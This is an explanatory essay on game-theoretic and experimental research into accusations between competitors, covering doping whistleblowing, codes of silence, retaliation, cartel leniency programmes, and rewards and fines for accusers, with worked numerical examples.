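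In a model with two witnesses, a judge convicts if the accused has probably committed at least one offence. When the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse. If one accusation could lead to a conviction, two would make it certain, and nobody would risk offending. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation. Because conviction takes two accusations, an offender can stay fairly safe by wronging only one person.

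An honest witness is less likely than a dishonest one to be supported by a second accusation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the accused wronged exactly one of two people, each equally likely to be the victim, and that victims accuse 30% of the time and non-victims 10%. A victim knows that the other person is not a victim, and so has a 10% chance of support. A non-victim has about a 17% chance, because the other person may be a victim. As the punishment becomes more severe, victims and non-victims become almost equally likely to accuse, and their reports lose nearly all their value as evidence. Offences then become more common, until the probability of guilt is almost high enough for the judge to convict without any reports.

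Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each charge separately. One witness's success then no longer depends on the other, and both reports become informative again. But this can lead to uncomfortable decisions. In their example, one defendant has almost certainly wronged one of two people, with a 49.5% probability for each. Another defendant faces a single charge that is 51% likely to be true. If the standard for conviction is 50%, the judge acquits the first defendant and convicts the second.

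A milder punishment can also help, because one accusation may then be enough for a conviction. Fewer people then offend, but those who still offend do so against both victims. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also considers paying a witness who is the only one to accuse. The payment offsets the retaliation, but it is expensive and gives the accuser and the accused a reason to collude. Finding more witnesses does not solve the problem, because in the model even a unanimous accusation is weaker evidence when there are more potential victims.

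### What the timing of an accusation reveals

In Pei and Strulovici's model, all witnesses decide at the same time, whereas in Lee and Suen's, an accuser can speak at once or wait to see whether someone else does. Since offenders tend to repeat their offences, a victim has more reason than a false accuser to expect a second accuser. In one example, a victim puts the chance of another victim at 60%, and a false accuser puts the chance of another false accuser at 20%.

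If the authorities act only after two reports, reporting first is useful only if someone else can follow. Victims are therefore more willing to report first. In the example, 41% of them report immediately, compared with 17% of false accusers. Once someone has reported, everyone who was waiting does too, because a second report is sure to succeed. Late reports are therefore more likely than prompt ones to be false.

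Two prompt reports have a likelihood ratio of 7.2, compared with 5.1 for a prompt report followed by a late one. If everyone reported immediately, the ratio would be 3. The public is right to give late reports less weight, but a late report that confirms an earlier one is still good evidence.

If a single report is enough for the authorities to act, the inference reverses. Victims can now leave the unpleasant task of reporting to someone else, and they are more likely than false accusers to think there is someone else. With the same numbers, Lee and Suen's formulas imply that 40% of victims and 80% of false accusers report immediately. A single prompt report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which makes guilt less likely, while a single late report has a ratio of about 2.7. Lee and Suen consider this standard implausibly low for an arrest, but it is less implausible for an agency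 that must open a file on every complaint.

### From victims to competitors

Pei and Strulovici's result requires an offender who can choose whom to wrong. Some business violations fit this description, such as selling below cost in one town to drive out a particular entrant. But a firm that secretly skips an expensive safety test gains an advantage over all its rivals at once. A rival that notices has reason to expect others have noticed too, so it is less likely to be the only accuser.

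A more serious difference between competitors and victims is their motives. In Pei and Strulovici's model, one witness's grudge is unrelated to another's, but competitors often share a motive because they all benefit when the market leader falls. In the first section's example, one accuser in ten stood to gain enough to accuse without evidence, and a single accusation raised the probability of guilt from 10% to 39%. If two rivals see separate evidence and have unrelated motives, accusations from both raise it to 78%. If they share a motive, so that either both or neither would accuse without evidence, two accusations raise it only to 42%, barely more than one accusation does.

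A shared motive also weakens Lee and Suen's argument about timing. A firm that falsely accuses the leader can expect other firms to join in, perhaps as confidently as an honest accuser can. If both are equally confident, timing doesn't help tell them apart, and if the false accuser is more confident, a prompt report is more suspicious than a delayed one. An honest competitor may also report late because, unlike a victim, who knows what happened, it may need months to work out that a rival's results are too good to be true.

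### Signs of a strategic accusation

A controller cannot see an accuser's motives or beliefs, but it can ask what the accuser would gain if the case failed. A complaint that arrives just before a merger vote or a licensing decision may benefit the accuser through the delay alone. A complaint announced to customers before it is filed may also benefit the accuser even if it fails. Such a gain is a reason to disregard the accusation itself and rely on the evidence, but it is not a sign that the accused is innocent. According to McAfee, the computer company Sun allegedly helped create the American government's case against Microsoft by supplying expert analysis and gathering testimony from other companies. Sun was a competitor with much to gain, yet in 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly.

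Checkable detail is reassuring because the controller makes fewer mistakes about facts it can verify, which makes false claims less profitable. A charge that a rival forged a test certificate is therefore easier to trust than a charge of predatory pricing. As Bourjade and colleagues point out, predatory pricing and ordinary competition can look alike at first and hurt rivals equally. But an honest accuser may have little detail to offer if, like the losing athlete, it has seen only the result. Strategic accusers can also produce the details that investigators look for. McAfee warns that firms that know what triggers an antitrust investigation can manipulate the data to trigger one, often in ways that seem innocent.

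Timing is harder to interpret. Before discounting a late accusation, the controller needs to know whether accusers expected the controller to act on one report or to wait for two. It can also compare the date of the complaint with the state of the competition at the time. A firm that tolerated a practice for years and complained only when its rival took the lead was probably responding to a larger prize, though its evidence may be just as good as before.

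The sums an accuser will pay or accept also give some indication of how strong the case is. Being willing to pay a large fee suggests confidence in the case, but a rich company may pay it simply to cause trouble. An offer to drop the matter for less than a defence would cost the accused suggests weak evidence, though a small firm with a strong case may make the same offer because it cannot afford a trial.

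## Interpreting silence between rivals

A controller that receives no accusations may be dealing with honest competitors, or with competitors who know of each other's violations and keep quiet. In the first worked example, silence from a rival that reports every warning sign lowers the probability of guilt from 10% to 2.3%. If the rival would lose more than it gains by reporting, it never reports, and its silence leaves the probability at 10%. A controller that thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely should lower its estimate only to 6.4%.

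In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) cite a finding that 99.1% of feedback on the auction site eBay was positive. They attribute this to the threat of retaliation, which made the ratings almost uninformative.

Rivals may stay silent about a violation because they fear retaliation, do not know about it, are guilty of the same thing, or expect the controller to do nothing.

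### Rivals who know too little

When rivals have poor information, reports fall by more than the number of violations they miss. Suppose the warning sign appears in 20% of guilty cases instead of 80%, and still in 5% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 of them guilty, rivals now see the sign in 20 guilty cases and 45 innocent ones. A rival that sees it puts the probability of guilt at 31%, just below the accusation threshold of 33%, so it says nothing. The controller therefore receives no reports, although rivals saw the sign in 65 cases.

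A channel that accepts suspicions as well as formal accusations could reveal these cases. If the loss from a rejected report, F, falls from 8 to 6, the threshold drops to 25% and the rival reports whenever it sees the sign. Each report is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but it is more useful than uninformative silence.

### Rivals who share the guilt

Suppose that two rivals break the same rule in every contest and each can prove that the other does. The first to accuse makes a net gain of G in that contest. From the next contest onwards, the other rival accuses in return at every opportunity, which lowers the first accuser's payoff by V per contest compared with mutual silence.

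Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a rival puts on the next contest relative to the present one. A loss in the next contest counts as δV today, a loss in the one after that as δ²V, and so on. The total is

δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1 − δ)

Mutual silence can last if neither rival gains by breaking it:

G ≤ δV/(1 − δ)

With G = 10 and V = 2, the future losses are worth 18 when δ is 0.9, which is more than G, so the rivals stay silent. When δ is 0.8, the losses are worth only 8, and each rival does better by accusing. The threshold for δ is G/(G + V), or about 0.83.

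The threat of a counter-accusation can keep rivals silent, and it is credible because accusing in return is also profitable. But silence is only one possible outcome, since both rivals will accuse if each expects the other to.

The value of δ reflects both patience and the chance of meeting again. Even perfectly patient rivals have a δ of only 0.8 if there is a one-in-five chance each season that one of them leaves the sport. A controller should therefore expect more reports from competitors who are about to retire, sell the business or move to another market. TU Darmstadt's *Kühnle, Felix*, a summary of a 2024 lecture by a sports scientist, gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose former teammates exposed him. People who have left a team have less to lose from its members' revenge.

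A long ban can also end the silence by keeping the accused away. With δ at 0.9, a five-season ban postpones the accuser's losses and reduces their present value from 18 to 10.6, which is still enough to deter an accusation worth 10. A six-season ban reduces it to 9.6, and the rival accuses. This works only if the banned competitor cannot retaliate from outside the sport, and someone with nothing left to lose may be willing to tell the controller what they know.

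Doubt makes silence easier to maintain. The rival that was 64% sure of a violation in the first worked example would gain about 5.5 from accusing instead of 10. With V = 2, it stays silent at any δ above about 0.73.

### How a pact would undo the doping model

In the doping model, a doped loser accuses the winner to collect a reward of 0.1. If the same two athletes meet repeatedly and agree never to accuse each other, both can dope every time without risk, because the controller tests only after an accusation. Each wins half the contests and earns 0.50 on average, compared with 0.45 when losers accuse. The one-time gain from accusing, G, is therefore 0.1, and the gain per contest from staying silent, V, is about 0.05, so the pact can last if δ is at least 0.66. Each athlete's doping rate rises from 10% to 100%, while the controller receives no accusations and runs no tests.

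Raising the reward to 0.64, the most the controller can afford, would make the pact harder to keep. The pact would then require a δ of about 0.92, but athletes who meet several times a year could easily have a δ that high.

The pact is profitable only while the controller trusts the silence. If the controller returns to random testing, each athlete earns 0.40, less than with accusations. Berentsen and colleagues are therefore right that athletes would not want to disable the reporting system if the controller would notice.

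The controller may take a long time to notice a pact from silence alone. Without a pact, losers accuse in only 1% of contests, so 100 contests in a row would pass without an accusation 36% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only after about 290 contests. Testing a few unaccused winners is much faster. Without a pact, about 18% of them are doped, so three positive tests in a row would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

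A pact among many competitors is more fragile in one respect, because a single defector can end it. *Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025) cites an experiment by Hamaguchi and colleagues in which price-fixing cartels were harder to sustain among seven firms than between two. But each member of a large field gains less by removing one rival, so G is smaller. The most promising source of reports is a competitor that knows about the violations but has not taken part, such as a recent entrant, because it has less to fear from a counter-accusation.

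### Codes of silence among honest colleagues

In Benoît and Dubra's 2004 model, a police union testifies in favour of every accused officer, so a court learns nothing from its testimony. Honest officers may still support this practice, even though it protects guilty colleagues, because it insures them against false accusations.

Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider give a different explanation in *Black Sheep and Walls of Silence* (2008). In their model, honest team members dislike a colleague's misconduct but do not report it, because they would lose the benefits of working with that colleague. V in the silence condition is then the value of the lost cooperation, so even a competitor with nothing to hide may keep quiet. Firms that compete for customers often also need each other as suppliers, research partners or fellow members of standards committees.

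Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, tested whether groups shun people who report. They divided 192 students into societies of 12, each starting as four groups of three. In every round, each student received a random amount of up to 300 points and was paid whatever amount they stated, so lying was profitable. The other members of the group could see both figures and report the group. If someone did, every member who had lied, including the reporter, paid a fine of three times their overstatement. Reporters received no reward.

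Every three rounds, one member of each full group had to leave and join a group again. In half the societies, these members were placed at random. In the other half, they could join a group only if all its members approved, and those members could see whether the applicant had reported anyone.

| | Places assigned at random | Places decided by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Students who lied, average per round | 35% | 53% |
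| Students who reported when they saw a lie | 32% | 17% |
| Lies that led to a fine | 56% | 24% |

With a fine of this size, lying is profitable on average only if the chance of being fined is below one in three, which was the case only in the second kind of society. The difference in lying appeared in the first three rounds, before any vote, so students seem to have anticipated the effect of the votes.

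Voters rejected 70% of candidates who had reported someone and 48% of those who had not. Students who had never lied also voted against reporters more often. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people may want to keep the option of lying when the temptation is large, or may find reporters self-righteous. Voters rejected only 30% of candidates with suspiciously high earnings, compared with 67% of the others.

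After the votes began, everyone lied in every round in about a fifth of the groups that chose their members, but in none of the randomly assigned groups. If the same students had been regrouped by chance, only 4% of groups would have been so dishonest. Liars had ended up together, and they almost never reported, because they would have had to pay the fine themselves. Reuben and Stephenson conclude that honest students were just as willing to report as before but saw fewer lies, which means that part of the apparent code of silence was due to students not knowing about the lies.

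The students were more colleagues than competitors. One student's lie did not harm the others, and reporting it did not help the reporter win. A competitor has stronger reasons to report, so such a code would probably be weaker between rivals that do not depend on each other than it was in the experiment.

### Retaliation and deliberately imprecise responses

Yuliya and Vitaliy Stepanov exposed systematic doping in Russian sport on German television in 2014, after fleeing the country. *Qualitative analysis of the factors associated with whistleblowing intentions among athletes* (Toner, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that someone later hacked the account that recorded Yuliya's whereabouts, and that the World Anti-Doping Agency found no other athlete's account had been compromised in this way.

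The Stepanovs spoke publicly, but a confidential report can be dangerous too. If only one or two rivals could have known about a violation, the start of an investigation is enough to identify the accuser. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem as follows:

1. The controller commits to two rates of investigation, one for competitors whom a rival has accused and one for those whom nobody has accused.
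2. A competitor decides whether to break the rule, and threatens to punish the rival if an investigation takes place.
3. The rival sees whether the competitor broke the rule, and decides whether to accuse it.
4. The competitor never sees the report. It sees only whether the controller investigates, and carries out its threat if so.

If the controller investigates every accused competitor and nobody else, a competitor under investigation knows that its rival accused it. The competitor can then threaten severe retaliation without ever having to carry it out, because the threat keeps the rival silent.

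If the controller also investigates some competitors whom nobody has accused, the threat becomes more burdensome for the competitor making it, who will sometimes have to punish a rival that kept quiet. The rival also has less reason to keep quiet, since it may be punished anyway.

The 2014 version of the paper uses example payoffs to show how large these effects can be. The competitor gains 5 from breaking the rule and loses 20 for each unit of harm it does to the rival. If it is investigated, it loses 10 if guilty and nothing if innocent. When a guilty competitor is investigated, the rival gains 4 if it reported the competitor and 1 if it did not. The table shows what these payoffs imply for different rates of investigation.

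| Investigated after an accusation | Investigated without one | Average cost of a violation if the competitor silences the rival | Average cost if the rival reports | Does the competitor break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 | yes, and the rival is silent |
| 100% | 1% | 0.91 | 10 | yes, and the rival is silent |
| 100% | 5.2% | 4.85 | 10 | yes, and the rival is silent |
| 51% | 5.2% | 5.03 | 5.10 | no |

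The competitor breaks the rule if either option costs less than 5. In the last row both cost at least 5, even though the controller ignores almost half of all accusations. An investigation is now weaker evidence that the rival talked, so the competitor needs a harsher threat to keep the rival quiet.

In this example, most of the protection comes from investigating competitors whom nobody has accused, and ignoring accusations adds little. A controller that investigated every accusation could also prevent the violation by raising the rate of unprompted investigations from 5.2% to 5.4%. The rate required depends on how easily the competitor can hurt its rival. If each unit of harm cost the competitor 2 instead of 20, the controller would have to investigate about 22% of unaccused competitors. That would be a heavy burden in an industry where a large firm can ruin a small one by cancelling a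 contract.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when the controller collects the reports. For example, a computer could change some answers from "no violation" to "violation" before anyone reads them. Then even a leaked report would not prove that the rival had accused anyone.

They also warn of two side effects, both likely among competitors. First, if investigations harm the innocent, more unprompted investigations make honesty less attractive and can increase violations. Second, the protection also covers malicious accusers. The rival in the example loses 2 when the controller investigates an innocent competitor, but a real competitor may gain from the disruption. The approach is safest when D, the gain from the accusation itself, is small.

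Legal protection for accusers involves a similar trade-off. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (*Whistleblower Protection*, 2018) found that protecting employees led to more reports. But some of the extra reports were unfounded, which made prosecutors less inclined to investigate and weakened deterrence.

### Controllers that prefer not to know

In Buechel and colleagues' model of an athlete, an organiser and its customers, the organiser stops testing because a scandal would drive the customers away. In their example, the organiser's payoff is 5 if it leaves a doped athlete untested and 8 if it catches the athlete and the customers stay. It would therefore keep testing if the support lost in a scandal reduced its payoff by less than 3. The loss in the example is 4, so it stops testing.

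Customers who understand this and become suspicious of a sport without scandals only partly reduce the damage. Buechel and colleagues calculate that athletes then dope about 59% of the time, still more than twice as often as when customers stay whatever happens. The organiser in this model can also represent an anti-doping agency, because agencies often depend on the cooperation of the sports they police.

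A controller that investigates few accusations discourages well-founded ones and encourages baseless ones. Suppose the controller in the first worked example investigates only some accusations, and that an accuser receives B or pays F only if it does. A rival that has seen the sign and gains nothing from the accusation itself will report only if the controller investigates more than 28% of accusations. A rival that has not seen the sign but gains 3 from the publicity will accuse if the controller investigates fewer than 26%, because the controller will probably never expose the accusation as baseless. The baseless accusations may then seem to justify the controller's inaction. This effect also limits how many accusations a controller can ignore in order to protect accusers.

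### What athletes and employees do

Toner and colleagues interviewed 33 competitive athletes from Greece, Spain, Romania, Serbia, Germany and the United Kingdom, none of whom had reported doping. The interviewers asked the athletes what they would do if they overheard a teammate telling two others about the benefits of steroids and where to buy them.

All of the athletes opposed doping, but many would have spoken to a doping teammate first, and some would have told no one else. One cited an unwritten rule that whatever athletes say in the locker room stays there. Others feared exclusion from the team or expected its leaders to suppress the complaint. Some were willing to report doping but did not know where. Loyalty, fear of retaliation, doubt that leaders would act, and not knowing where to report were all plausible causes of silence among these athletes.

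Several athletes would report only if a long ban followed. One saw no point in taking the risk for a warning. Toner and colleagues note that a long ban also spares the reporter from meeting the banned athlete for some time, as a ban does in the silence condition.

Another athlete would have felt more comfortable reporting if seven others had stood by him. In Pei and Strulovici's model, when punishment is severe, each potential accuser is also more willing to report if others are likely to. A whole team can therefore know about a violation and stay silent because each member is waiting for someone else to report it.

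These answers concern a hypothetical case involving a teammate. An athlete from a rival team would feel less loyalty but would also be less likely to overhear the conversation. Researchers have begun to study people who did report. TU Darmstadt's *Whistleblowing on Doping in Sports* describes a project to interview them and analyse publicly known cases. *Structural dynamics of whistleblowing on doping in sport* (2025), a qualitative study, examines the social conditions that influence whether athletes, coaches and other insiders report doping. Interviews with people who reported can explain how they overcame the pressure to stay silent, but not how many others gave in to it.

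Competition between firms might also discourage their own employees from reporting. Ioannidis tested this with 240 participants in Birmingham and Cambridge. Each firm had a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's earnings by solving a set of multiplication problems or by breaking the law, which took money from six other participants who represented the public. Employees shared in the earnings and could pay 25 points to report a manager who broke the law. The manager then lost 70 points. In half the sessions, three firms also competed. The one with the highest earnings received 50% more, and the other two lost 25%.

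With competition, the share of employees willing to report fell from 30.7% to 25.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of managers' decisions that broke the law rose from 8.3% to 22.6%, but this increase is only marginally significant, partly because there were just 48 managers. Ioannidis adds in *The sound of silence*, a later version of the paper, that reporting fell significantly in Birmingham but did not change in Cambridge. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that competition silences employees. It also provides no direct evidence about rivals, who would gain from a report that costs the employees money.

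### What a change in the number of reports reveals

Ioannidis's figures show that the number of reports can be misleading. If the differences are real, competition makes employees less willing to report violations, but the number of reported violations still rises from about 2.5 to 5.8 per 100 decisions. Unreported violations rise from about 5.8 to 16.8. A controller who counted only reports might conclude that employees had become more willing to speak up.

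UK Anti-Doping received 75 reports of suspected doping in 2021 and 211 in 2024, according to City AM's *Record numbers of UK Anti-Doping whistleblowers come forward*. The reporting service opened only in 2020, so much of the increase may have come from athletes learning that it existed. The number fell to 185 in 2025, according to Insider Sport's *Could WhatsApp be the new front line in the fight against doping?* (2026). The drop could mean that doping declined or that people became less willing to report it.

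Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable when the controller does not know what accusers gain and fear. Any rate of complaints is then compatible with any level of violation, from none to universal.

A controller can learn more by changing its rates of investigation for accused and other firms in the same proportion. Suppose it investigates 20% of accused firms and 2% of the others in one group, and doubles both rates in a second, similar group. The ratio between the rates is the same in both groups, so an investigation is equally strong evidence that a rival talked, and it takes the same threats to silence rivals. Any difference in complaints must therefore come from a difference in violations, which higher rates of investigation can only reduce. If rivals complain about 12% of firms in the first group and 7% in the second, the extra investigations must have stopped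 at least 5% of firms from breaking the rule.

This gives only a minimum, and no information if the complaints do not change. It also requires many similar firms that the controller can divide into groups. In an industry with only a few competitors, the controller has to inspect some firms that nobody has accused to learn what their rivals' silence means.

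## Setting rewards, fines and immunity for accusers

A controller can also encourage honest reports by changing what rivals gain and lose from reporting. Immunity lowers c for an accuser that also broke the rule, a reward raises B, and a fine for rejected accusations raises F. The controller can also decide who within the accused firm is penalized, which affects how many violations there are to report. All of these measures can backfire.

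### Immunity for a guilty reporter

Leniency is most developed in the law on cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Without leniency, a member that reports its cartel would normally pay a fine along with the others, and this fine is part of c. The US Department of Justice began offering leniency in 1978, and in 1993 extended it to firms that come forward after an investigation has begun. More than 50 jurisdictions have since adopted similar programmes.

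*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models how leniency affects firms that collude repeatedly. The authority announces a full fine and a reduced one, and reviews some industries in each period. If a cartel member confesses during a review, the authority convicts the whole cartel at once, and every firm that cooperates pays the reduced fine. If nobody confesses, the case takes another period and may fail.

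Suppose the authority reviews a cartel in 20% of periods and wins half of its cases without a confession. The full fine is 100, and a member that confesses pays 30. A member that stays silent expects to pay 10 per period before any review and 50 once a review opens, so at that point confessing lowers its expected fine. But members that plan from the start to confess if reviewed expect to pay only 6 per period, so leniency also reduces the expected cost of collusion.

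Motta and Polo conclude that leniency is still worthwhile if the authority lacks the resources to prevent collusion, because confessions interrupt more cartels and free staff for new cases. Leniency stops working if resources are so scarce that the authority rarely wins. In the example, nobody would confess if the authority won fewer than 30% of its cases. Leniency must also remain available after a review has begun. Otherwise, no firm in the model would confess, because a firm that found collusion worthwhile last period faces the same risks in this one.

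The firms in this model confess together or not at all, but real cartel members usually come forward alone. Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, explains this by giving each firm its own estimate of the authority's chance of winning without a confession. The two firms in his model have already stopped colluding and only want to minimise their penalties. A firm may apply for leniency because it fears conviction (the prosecution effect) or because it fears its partner will apply first (the pre-emption effect).

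If the fines stay at 100 and 30 but only one firm can receive leniency, two applicants have an equal chance of getting it, and each expects to pay 65. A firm that sees a 20% chance of the authority proving its case if neither firm applies would stay silent if it were sure its partner would too, because it would expect to pay 20 by staying silent and 30 by applying. If the partner applies, however, a silent firm pays 100. The firm therefore applies if it thinks its partner is more than 22% likely to do so. If it puts the authority's chance at 15% instead, that threshold rises to 30%.

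This fear can spread. Firms that think the authority has more than a 30% chance of winning apply because they fear conviction. Because such firms exist, those that put the chance at 20% may apply too, which in turn worries firms that put it at 15%. Harrington finds that if leniency is generous enough, every firm applies, however weak it thinks the case is. If two firms had shared their information, they could have seen that the case was weak and stayed silent. An authority that becomes slightly better at winning cases can therefore attract many more applications.

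Harrington illustrates unequal information with Archer Daniels Midland, which belonged to cartels in both citric acid and sodium gluconate. Once the company knew of the American investigation into citric acid, it had more reason than its partners in the sodium gluconate cartel to expect that cartel to be investigated next.

### Why a co-conspirator's evidence is different

Motta and Polo assume that one member's evidence is enough to convict the whole cartel, because each member may have minutes of meetings or copies of the messages the firms used to coordinate. For a cartel member, q is 1 and the accusation is almost certain to succeed. The outside competitor in the first worked example had only a warning sign and was 64% sure. Immunity would not improve its evidence, and it doesn't need immunity if it has broken no rule.

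A firm that invented a cartel would also harm itself, because it would be admitting to an offence and, under American leniency, would still be liable for its customers' losses, although not for the usual triple damages. A guilty firm could still exaggerate its partners' role. Motta and Polo's model cannot show how often this would happen, because they assume that the authority never convicts an innocent firm.

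Leniency is less useful when rivals break the same rule separately. If two firms each skip a safety test, either can confess, but its records are not evidence against the other. Immunity then removes part of c without raising q. It also protects the accuser from counter-accusations over past violations but not future ones, so rivals that plan to keep breaking the rule still have a reason to keep quiet.

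### Leniency and rewards in the laboratory

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports cartel experiments with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Participants played in pairs as competing firms, and each chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but one could earn 296 by undercutting to 7, which left the other with 20.

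A pair that agreed to discuss prices became a cartel. In each round, the authority had a 10% chance of discovering it and fining both members 200. Members could also report the cartel, either before or after they saw each other's prices. With fines alone, a reporter paid the full 200. Under leniency, the only member to report paid nothing, and under the reward scheme, the only member to report received the partner's 200 fine.

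| | No enforcement | Fines alone | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported by a member, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, but the average price was about the same as with no enforcement, because the surviving cartels charged more. Participants who undercut a partner under leniency usually reported the cartel as well. The pair then rarely colluded again and often competed fiercely. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the prospect of such competition discouraged betrayal.

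With fines alone, the option to report helped cartels enforce their agreements. When only the partner had cheated on the agreed price, participants reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though this cost them 200. In the Rome sessions, removing the option to report lowered the average cartel price from 5.0 to 3.6.

Rewards brought prices closest to the competitive level. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. However, participants tried to start cartels more often than under leniency, apparently to lure a partner into an offence and collect the reward. A price agreement that lasts one round does little harm, but a controller should be more cautious about paying guilty reporters when even a brief violation is dangerous.

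*Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) reports an Amsterdam experiment in which leniency also lowered prices. Participants played in 52 groups of three, which stayed together for at least 20 rounds. Whoever charged the lowest price took the whole market. Groups formed cartels 47% of the time when discussing prices was legal, 27% when they risked a fine, and 13% when members could also apply for leniency. Under leniency, no cartel lasted more than one round, and at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, compared with about 75% in the other versions.

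Bigoni and colleagues suggest that these fixed groups never recovered from early betrayals, whereas their own participants sometimes changed partners and could try again. Bigoni and colleagues also let members report before prices became public, while Hinloopen and Soetevent did not. The designs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Both experiments restricted what participants could say to each other. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, allowed free conversation and found little effect of leniency. Real executives can usually talk freely, so the more restrictive experiments may overstate how easily leniency breaks up a cartel.

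*Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) reviews two ways a leniency program's terms can weaken it. If too many members of a cartel receive reduced fines, none of them needs to hurry to report, a problem that Catarina Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo call "leniency inflation". In one experiment, excluding ringleaders from leniency made firms more willing to become ringleaders, perhaps because others trust a partner who cannot gain by reporting them.

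An accuser granted immunity by the controller may still face other costs. Leniency applications in Europe have fallen considerably, and one suggested reason is a 2014 directive that made it easier for a cartel's victims to claim compensation. The risk of such claims raises c even if the authority waives its own fine.

### Rewards and false reports

A competitor that benefits from a rival's punishment may not need a reward to report it. But in a field of ten equal contestants, removing one rival is worth only about 0.2 to each of the others. With the other payoffs unchanged, a contestant that was 64% sure would need a reward of about 1.2 to report. If D also shrinks as the field grows, the reward would have to be about 5.7.

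Rewards seem to produce more reports. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct. In the United States, the False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the federal government. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study of fraud at large American companies in which employees exposed 41% of cases in industries where the Act offered rewards, compared with 14% elsewhere. The industries may differ in other ways, but Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied court decisions that increased the Act's financial incentives. More people then filed lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional cases were not mostly baseless.

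Fiorin found in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* that rewards can also discourage reporting, because people dislike being paid to harm others. He asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and paid some of them for reporting absences. Firms that already profit from a rival's punishment probably feel less of this reluctance.

The danger of a large reward is that it can make lying profitable if the court sometimes errs. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, if the court is wrong 20% of the time and F is 50, a false report loses 20 on average when the reward is 100, but gains 20 when the reward is 300. The sanction has to rise with the reward, because honesty depends on the ratio between them:

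odds that a false report succeeds < F/B < odds that a true report succeeds

With 20% errors, these odds are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so a reward of 100 works with any sanction between 25 and 400. With 40% errors, the range narrows to between 67 and 150. A sanction equal to the reward works if the court errs less than half the time.

Retaliation changes this result. If the court is wrong 40% of the time, the reward and the sanction are both 100 and retaliation costs 30, an honest employee loses 10 on average by reporting. Buccirossi and colleagues show that the reward should then equal the sanction plus twice the cost of retaliation (F + 2c), or 160 here. With that reward, an employee gains 26 on average from an honest report and loses 26 on average from a false one.

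Sanctions of this size are often impractical. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays accusers 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, and few employees could afford a fine as large as the reward. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore want criminal penalties for fabricated reports. A small firm that accuses a large one could also be unable to afford the fine.

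The sanction must be even larger for a competitor with a positive D. With a reward of 100, a 20% error rate and no retaliation, a competitor that gains 40 from the publicity will lie unless F is above 75, compared with 25 without that gain. The controller could also keep the reward small without reducing the accused's penalty, as McAfee and colleagues propose for antitrust damages.

Protection for accusers can also be a kind of D, because an employee who expects to be dismissed can make a report to keep the job. In a 2017 version of the protection experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, Muehlheusser and his co-authors found that fraudulent reports did less harm under a stricter standard that based protection on facts instead of the accuser's belief.

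Even an honest accuser may prefer to be paid to stay silent. If the accuser's reward and sanction are both 100 and the error rate is 20%, a true report is worth 60 on average. A guilty firm facing a fine of 500 expects to lose 400, so both sides gain from any secret payment between 60 and 400. The reward and the sanction would each have to exceed 667 to rule this out, unless such a deal was difficult to arrange. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore oppose making employees report internally before they can claim a reward. Requiring competitors to raise their concerns with the rival first would create the same opportunity for a secret deal.

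### Fines for rejected accusations

A fine for rejected accusations can stop an accuser that has no evidence but gains from the publicity. It can also keep an honest competitor that is unsure from accusing. The table uses the payoffs from the first worked example (B = 10 and c = 1) and assumes the controller makes no mistakes.

| Accuser | Belief that the rival is guilty | D | Accuses only if F is below |
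|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign, small gain from publicity | 2.3% | 3 | 2.3 |
| No warning sign, large gain from publicity | 2.3% | 9 | 8.4 |
| Weak warning sign | 31% | 3 | 7.3 |
| Strong warning sign | 64% | 3 | 23.3 |

A fine of 15 stops both accusers that have seen nothing, and the one with strong evidence still reports. But it also stops the competitor with weak evidence. No single fine can avoid this, because that competitor reports only if F is below 7.3, which is too low to deter the accuser with a D of 9. A fine of 30 stops all four from reporting.

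Higher fines can partly make up for an inaccurate controller. In the previous example with a 35% error rate, a rival that had seen no sign began to accuse, but raising the fine F from 8 to 9 would stop it. An inaccurate controller also rejects more true accusations, so the rival with strong evidence stops reporting once the fine exceeds about 16, instead of 23.3.

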